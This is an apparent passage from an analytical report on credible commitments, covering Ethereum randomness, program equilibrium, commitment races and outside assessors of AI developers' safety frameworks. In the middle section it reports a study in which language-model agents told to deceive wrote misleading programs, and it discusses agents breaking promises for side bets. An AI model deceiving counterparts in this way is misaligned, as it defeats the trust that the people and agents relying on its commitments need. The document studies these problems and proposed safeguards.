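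For withheld randomness, the right size depends on what the agent knows when it decides. The table uses a $1,000 prize and a 10% chance of winning each draw, and leaves out any lost block reward.

| What the agent knows before it reveals | Most it can gain by withholding | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both results, as in Ethereum | $1,000 | More than $1,000 |
| It has lost, and a new draw will follow | $100 on average | More than $100 |
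| Neither result | $0 | None |

In the first case, the agent benefits from withholding only when publishing would lose and withholding would win, which happens 9% of the time. Its average gain is therefore $90, but a $90 deposit would hardly deter it, because it would still come out $910 ahead whenever it had the chance to cheat.

Large deposits also punish honest mistakes. According to Alpturer and colleagues, people who run a single validator miss 1% to 2% of their turns by accident. With a $1,000 deposit at stake each turn, this would cost them an average of $10 to $20 per turn, a large share of the average winnings of $100. The researchers therefore propose a penalty that is heaviest for missing the final turn, shrinks to zero eight turns back, and increases when several misses occur together. The penalty must be larger when the cheater holds a larger share of deposits or can profit more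 from cheating.

A deposit works only if the contract can verify whether the agent kept its promise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that smart contracts are useless without a reliable digital connection to the relevant facts. A contract can check a hash on its own, but it needs such a connection to confirm that a lorry arrived. A forfeited deposit must also go to someone independent. If the seller's owner secretly controls the buyer, the deposit returns to him. And if the agent has placed a side bet on the random number, it may have far more to gain from breaking its promise than the contract's designer expected.

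Agents may also negotiate bad contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents wrote their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language. The agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

A delay could make the deposit unnecessary. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that is slow to do but quick to check. Ethereum could pass the validators' contributions through one before using the result. If the fastest machine needed 20 seconds and a validator had to publish within 12, the validator would have to decide whether to publish before knowing the result of either choice. Its chance would go back to 10% either way.

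This would fail if someone built a much faster machine. eth2book reports that Ethereum has no active plan to adopt such a function, and that recent research has made adoption more distant because the functions are hard to construct.

Two other repairs reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) describes a method that randomises the order in which participants open their sealed contributions. With ten participants, an agent would open last a tenth of the time, and its 19% chance would fall to about 10.9%. Longer epochs also help, because a smaller proportion of turns are at the end. However, *Forking the RANDAO* concludes that none of the short-term measures it considers fully solves the problem.

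### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can also make a promise credible by showing how they will decide. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) observed that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players normally end up with 1 each.

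Now each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

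The program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other player's code would make it defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies sturdier programs that simulate the opponent's program. If two programs each started by simulating the other, neither would finish. Each can avoid this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise copying what the other does in the simulation. At 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate even if their code looks different.

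Language models can do some of this reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled nearly all the labels in the code.

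An agent that reads another program can encourage cooperation even if it sometimes misjudges that program. Suppose the agent cooperates only when it judges the other program to be cooperative, and is right with probability *p*. Against this agent, a program that always cooperates earns an average of 3*p*, while one that always defects earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns more if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The 88% accuracy is well above this threshold, but it was measured on strategies from a public library, whose writers had no reason to disguise them.

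In the same study, agents based on one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs for two games and revised them after seeing the opponent's code. Agents instructed to deceive wrote misleading programs but did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over the population in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both.

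Program equilibrium also requires that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such commitments can fail when others can't inspect all the code or its owner can change it after inspection. Both are likely with a language model, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they could read a program.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes checking each action instead of the agent. Two parties sign a contract, and the agent works inside a controlled environment. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract will still hold. If the proof is wrong, the action doesn't run. If the agent can't prove that it has reached the goal, the contract ends with a refund. This works however dishonest the agent is, but the guarantees depend on the system describing each tool accurately. For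 example, a proof that a payment stays under $500 doesn't guarantee that limit if the payment tool adds a fee missing from its description.

### Racing to commit first

A commitment device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such devices could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could prevent people from intervening when the stakes are high.

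The ability to make binding commitments can reward whichever agent commits first. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and would normally take $50 each. If one irrevocably commits to demanding $80, the other can only accept $20 or get nothing. But if each makes this commitment before seeing the other's, their demands add up to $160 and neither gets anything.

Let *q* be the chance that the other agent commits at the same time. Committing earns 80(1 − *q*) on average, while waiting earns 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*), so committing is better if *q* is below 60%. If each agent commits 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, but negotiations fail 36% of the time and each agent averages $32, compared with $50 if neither could commit.

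*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who judge actions only by their expected consequences may want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. An agent that stops to learn more may find that others have already committed, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that two sides could lock themselves into threats and both have to carry them out, but disputes that agents would face so much time pressure. This objection has some force, because a commitment gains nothing until the other side sees and believes it. Current agents can't easily prove how they will behave. Smart contracts and readable code would make that proof easier, so they could also make a race more likely.

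One possible remedy is a delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. During the delay, both agents could see that their demands were incompatible and withdraw, though each would prefer that the other withdraw. Unlike the cooling-off period for executives, this delay would give agents time to learn something before being bound.

Conditional commitments could work better. An agent could commit to demanding $80, or $50 if the other agent has also made a commitment. Two such agents would get $50 each. An agent that left out the condition would get nothing against one that included it, because $80 and $50 add up to more than $100. For this to work, each agent must be able to read the other's commitment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that future agents running AI companies could similarly promise not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient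 safeguards, as long as others did the same.

Conditions help only with events that somebody foresaw. If an agent has committed to selling its shares when the price drops below $50, a faulty data feed that reports $5 will trigger the sale. The agent's owner could keep the right to stop the sale, but then other agents would have to trust the owner not to use that right whenever keeping the promise would lose money.

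## Which repairs carry over to AI commitments

The 2022 trading rules nearly eliminated share sales made soon after an executive adopted a plan. An AI developer could write similar rules into its safety framework, but releasing a model differs from selling shares in ways that affect which rules would work.

### How safety decisions differ from share sales

Researchers could detect abuse of trading plans because they had thousands of sales and a market price for each. A share price might typically move by 30% in six months for reasons unrelated to the executive. With that much variation, it takes about 600 sales to tell an average fall of 2.5% from chance. Larcker and colleagues had more than 20,000 plans, whereas METR found twelve published safety frameworks at the end of 2025.

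The harm from a bad safety decision may also never appear. If weakening a safeguard doubles the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 100 releases safely falls only from 90% to 82%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of whether the safeguard mattered. Outsiders have to check what they can see at the time, such as dates, versions and reasons.

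Safety frameworks also need more revision than trading plans do. A rule about a model that nobody has built may turn out to be useless or harmful, whereas an instruction to sell 10,000 shares in March doesn't become mistaken because people learn more about finance. A ban on amendments would keep bad safety rules in place.

Competition is the third difference. An executive who waits 90 days to sell doesn't lose her shares to a colleague who didn't wait, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers. Still, a developer can make some promises alone because keeping them puts it at little disadvantage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to let outside evaluators work inside it (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Rules about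 dates and notices are closer to these promises than to a general pause, since they usually cause delays of weeks at most.

Company lawyers also checked executives' plans. Honigsberg and Jackson cite research showing that active oversight by a company's chief lawyer substantially reduces informed trading. They also describe a 2020 settlement in which the SEC criticised Andeavor's poor procedures for checking whether it had inside information before it bought back shares. A developer would similarly need someone who checks which version of the framework is in force before each release and has the authority to stop the release.

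### What it should cost to leave a commitment

A promise that can't be broken is credible, but it keeps mistaken rules in force. Letting the developer break it without penalty would fix that, but the promise would no longer be credible. A compromise is to let the developer withdraw, with a penalty.

Suppose a developer's rules block 100 releases over several years. In 80 cases the rule is sound, and breaking it would earn the developer between $0 and $200 million. In the other 20 the rule is mistaken, and keeping it would cost the developer between $0 and $1 billion for no benefit. All amounts within each range are equally likely, and the developer pays the exit fee whenever breaking the rule would earn or save it more than the fee.

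| Exit fee | Sound rules broken, out of 80 | Mistaken rules escaped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| $100 million | 40 | 18 |
| $200 million | 0 | 16 |
| $500 million | 0 | 10 |
| No exit allowed | 0 | 0 |

A fee of $200 million works best here because it stops every opportunistic exit and still allows most of the justified ones. This assumes that mistaken rules can cost far more than sound ones. If mistaken rules also cost at most $200 million, the same fee would keep all 20 of them in force. A fee only filters exits by the size of the gain, so someone also needs to check whether the reason for each exit is good.

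Companies face a similar choice when they buy back their own shares. They can choose when to buy as they go, or they can set the purchases in advance under Rule 10b5-1, giving up some flexibility for more legal protection and more time in which they may buy. *Payout Policy Trade-Offs and the Rise of 10b5-1 Preset Repurchase Plans*, by Bonaime, Harford and Moore, found that companies that announced preset plans completed more of their buybacks, and did so faster, and that share prices reacted more favourably to these announcements. The plans may not have caused all of this, because companies already determined to buy may have been more likely to choose them.

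Bonaime and colleagues also found that companies with other sources of financial flexibility were more likely to precommit. OpenAI was in a similar position when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had other new models to sell. A developer that depends on a single release would find a binding promise much more expensive and would be under more pressure to break a nonbinding one.

People who want to save money or stop smoking can use commitment contracts, in which they lose a deposit if they fail. They choose the amount while calm, when it is easy to underestimate temptation. A smoker might think a cigarette will never be worth more than $50 to her, and deposit $60. On a bad evening it is worth $100, so she smokes and loses the deposit. She would have been better off with no contract, or with a $150 deposit, which would have kept her from smoking. A developer that sets its own penalty could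 make the same mistake. It could also choose a small penalty on purpose, because outsiders may be impressed that a penalty exists without knowing how much the developer could gain by breaking the commitment.

### Five repairs and how developers could get round them

The table adapts the repairs to safety frameworks, to AI evaluations that a developer registers in advance, and to AI agents.

| Repair | Safety framework | Registered evaluation | AI agent |
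|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for weakening | Amendment takes effect after 90 days | An easier test counts as evidence of safety only for the next model | One hour's notice before withdrawing from a deal |
| One live version | One numbered text, which no blog post or model report can alter | One plan for each model and danger | One sealed plan for each owner and question |
| Same-day notice with reasons | Publish the change and list the models it affects | Report an abandoned test on the day it stops | Tell everyone who relied on the promise |
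| Outside record | An assessor keeps every dated version | A registry keeps the plan and a log of all runs | A public registry keeps the promise and its status |
| Stake lost on breach | Money held by a third party | The model counts as dangerous if the developer departs from the plan without saying so | A deposit larger than the most it could gain |

**Waiting periods.** Anthropic's past amendments give some idea of what a 90-day wait would have changed.

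| Amendment | Took effect | With a 90-day wait | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for defining the next level dropped | 31 March 2025 | 29 June 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded | 14 May 2025 | 12 August 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May |
| General pause dropped | 24 February 2026 | 25 May 2026 | British government tests of Mythos Preview in April |
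| Research threshold raised | 8 July 2026 | 6 October 2026 | Cut-off date for the August risk report on 15 July |

Under this rule, the original security standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet it, delay the release or pay to leave the commitment. But if Anthropic had known about the rule, it might have proposed the change in February. A waiting period works only if it is longer than the developer can plan ahead, and developers usually plan releases months in advance. A longer wait would catch more amendments made for convenience, but it would also keep mistaken rules in force for longer.

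The 90-day wait should apply only to amendments that weaken a commitment, since there is no reason to delay extra protection. Some amendments both strengthen and weaken a commitment. When Anthropic changed its threshold for biological weapons in 2026, it lowered the amount of damage that counted but required the model to do more of an expert's work to meet the threshold. The simplest solution is to apply both the old and new thresholds during the 90 days, so that the developer can't do anything that either version forbids.

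A developer could get around the waiting period by filing a weakening amendment every month and withdrawing each one it didn't need. It would then never have to wait more than about a month to weaken the rule. This is a version of the overlapping trading plans that the SEC banned. The commitment could prevent this by allowing only one pending amendment to each rule and barring the developer from refiling a withdrawn one for a year. Waiting periods also give developers a reason to start with weak rules, because they can strengthen a rule at once but can't easily reverse the change.

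Even an hour's notice can be expensive for an agent. If the price of a part is falling quickly, the agent has to keep buying at the old price until the hour is over, and a seller who knows this can sell it more parts. The agent could limit the loss by capping purchases during the notice period.

**Keeping a single version in force** takes little effort, though a developer that operates in California, New York and Europe may have to explain the same rule in several documents. Developers are most likely to get around this requirement by moving a promise from the framework to a nonbinding roadmap, so moving a promise should count as deleting it. New interpretations, such as the disputed one for GPT-5.3-Codex, should also count as amendments.

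Same-day notice would make backdating much harder than the 30-day deadlines in state law do, but it could also help thieves. If a developer announces that it no longer requires two people to approve copies of a model's weights, it tells thieves which employees to bribe. The developer could instead give the full text of the change to an outside record-holder immediately, tell the public only that it had weakened a security rule, and publish the details after fixing the problem.

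Developers can also weaken a notice by giving vague reasons for the amendment. A convenient amendment would be harder to hide if developers had to list in the notice any models now in training or testing that they could release under the new text but not the old. A false list could then lead to penalties under laws against misleading statements.

**Stakes.** Money set aside as a stake can't go into research or computing, but this cost is modest for the largest developers. A $600 million stake would be about 1% of what Anthropic hoped to raise by selling shares in late 2026. The more serious risk is that the developer chooses too small a stake, or that the holder later returns the money. The amount could depend on the developer's own forecast of what a release will earn, as long as it makes the forecast before it knows whether the rule will restrict the release.

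Evaluation commitments can use a non-monetary stake. If a developer runs extra tests without reporting them, the model could count as having crossed the threshold, which would make its safeguards compulsory. This removes the benefit of selective reporting, but a developer could still evade the rule by running informal trials before registering the plan.

### A sample clause

A developer could combine these repairs in a clause like this one:

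1. Version 4 of this framework, filed with the assessor on 4 January 2027, is the only version in force.
2. If an amendment or new interpretation permits something that version 4 forbids, it takes effect 90 days after filing. Other changes take effect at once.
3. The developer publishes each change on the day it files it, with its reasons and a list of affected models.
4. The developer may use a pending amendment early if the assessor confirms that the old rule is mistaken, without having seen the affected test results. Each request costs $60 million, whatever the answer.
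5. In an emergency, the developer may depart from the framework without permission. It must announce this the same day and pay $250 million.
6. A breach that the developer doesn't announce costs $600 million.

The payments go to a fund that neither the developer nor the assessor controls. Otherwise, the assessor would profit from requests and breaches.

Now suppose the developer plans to release a model on 11 June 2027. Its framework requires the model to refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous biology questions. On 1 June, the model refuses 965 of them, or 96.5%. The staff read the 35 questions it answered and conclude 30 are harmless, such as how to prevent botulism when bottling vegetables. Without those 30, the model would have refused 965 of 970, or 99.5%, so the rule appears to be mistaken.

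The staff may be right, but they looked for errors only among the questions the model failed. If the developer files an amendment that day, it takes effect on 30 August, 80 days after the planned release. At $200 million for a three-month delay, waiting would cost about $180 million.

The developer can instead pay $60 million for a review. The assessor's biologists read all 1,000 questions without knowing which ones the model answered, and mark the harmless ones.

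| | The mistake is real | The mistake is mostly an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the biologists mark as harmless | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, questions the model had refused | 10 | 8 |
| Corrected score | 955 of 960 (99.5%) | 957 of 980 (97.7%) |
| Result | Release on 11 June | No early release |

The fee discourages weak requests. Since approval would save about $180 million, paying $60 million makes sense only if the developer thinks its chance of success is more than one in three. If the biologists disagree, the developer can improve its model, or wait until 30 August and release it under its own amendment. The clause can delay a bad amendment and make it public, but can't stop it.

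The review works well here because the biologists can check the mistake quickly. They could not have settled Anthropic's argument in May 2025 about whether employees were likely to steal a model, since this depended on a judgement about rare events. A developer with an argument like that would have to wait or use the emergency exit.

The emergency exit costs more than the delay, so the developer wouldn't use it just to release the model on time. It might use it if criminals were attacking hospitals through a software flaw that only the new model could find. The fee would then punish the developer for helping, so a refund for genuine emergencies would be fairer. But refunds weaken the deterrent. If the developer expected to get its money back half the time, the fee would have to exceed $360 million to outweigh a gain of $180 million.

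Hiding a breach has to cost more than leaving openly. With a 50% chance of being caught, hiding a breach costs $300 million on average, compared with $250 million for leaving openly. Below about a 42% chance, hiding it would be cheaper, so the clause depends heavily on the assessor's ability to catch breaches.

### External assessors as record-holders

Several developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given METR staff "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the information and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's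 own risk teams.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

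| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed areas and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in set categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
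| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes.

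Redaction has mattered more in some reports than in others. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions removed most of the key evidence from its November assessment of Anthropic's research, but METR published a table there of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

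OpenAI's terms are stricter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

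Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

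Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention that promise and instead presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies. A company that has made two promises can therefore report the one it kept and leave out the other.

Assessors have limited bargaining power because the companies control access. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise during development. Two months later, it accepted narrower terms, which it described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This was probably still better than no access, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly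 how the terms limited its work.

Keeping a record of commitments requires much less access than assessing a model's risks. The assessor needs a dated copy of each framework, test plan and amendment, but not the developer's Slack messages. If a document is confidential, the developer can deposit its hash instead, as an agent does with a sealed plan. The same method could preserve a dated record of internal drafts. The developer would have to number the drafts and deposit all of them, since otherwise it could later reveal only those that support its case.

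A record-holder also has to stay long enough. Transluce's six weeks would end before a 90-day waiting period did, even if both began on the same day. Apollo Research's four months would cover one waiting period, but not the years over which a developer might change its framework.

The rules on employee statements could also hide the reason for an amendment. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told the assessor that OpenAI had relaxed a rule because it had failed a security check, the assessor might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

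Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. However, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto, but the objection about revocable authority still applies.

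Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a developer that dislikes an assessor's findings could decline to renew the agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The developer could reduce this problem for record-keeping by depositing the same hashes with several organisations, so that ending one agreement would not erase the record. Protecting an assessor's access to people and models would probably require a law. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.
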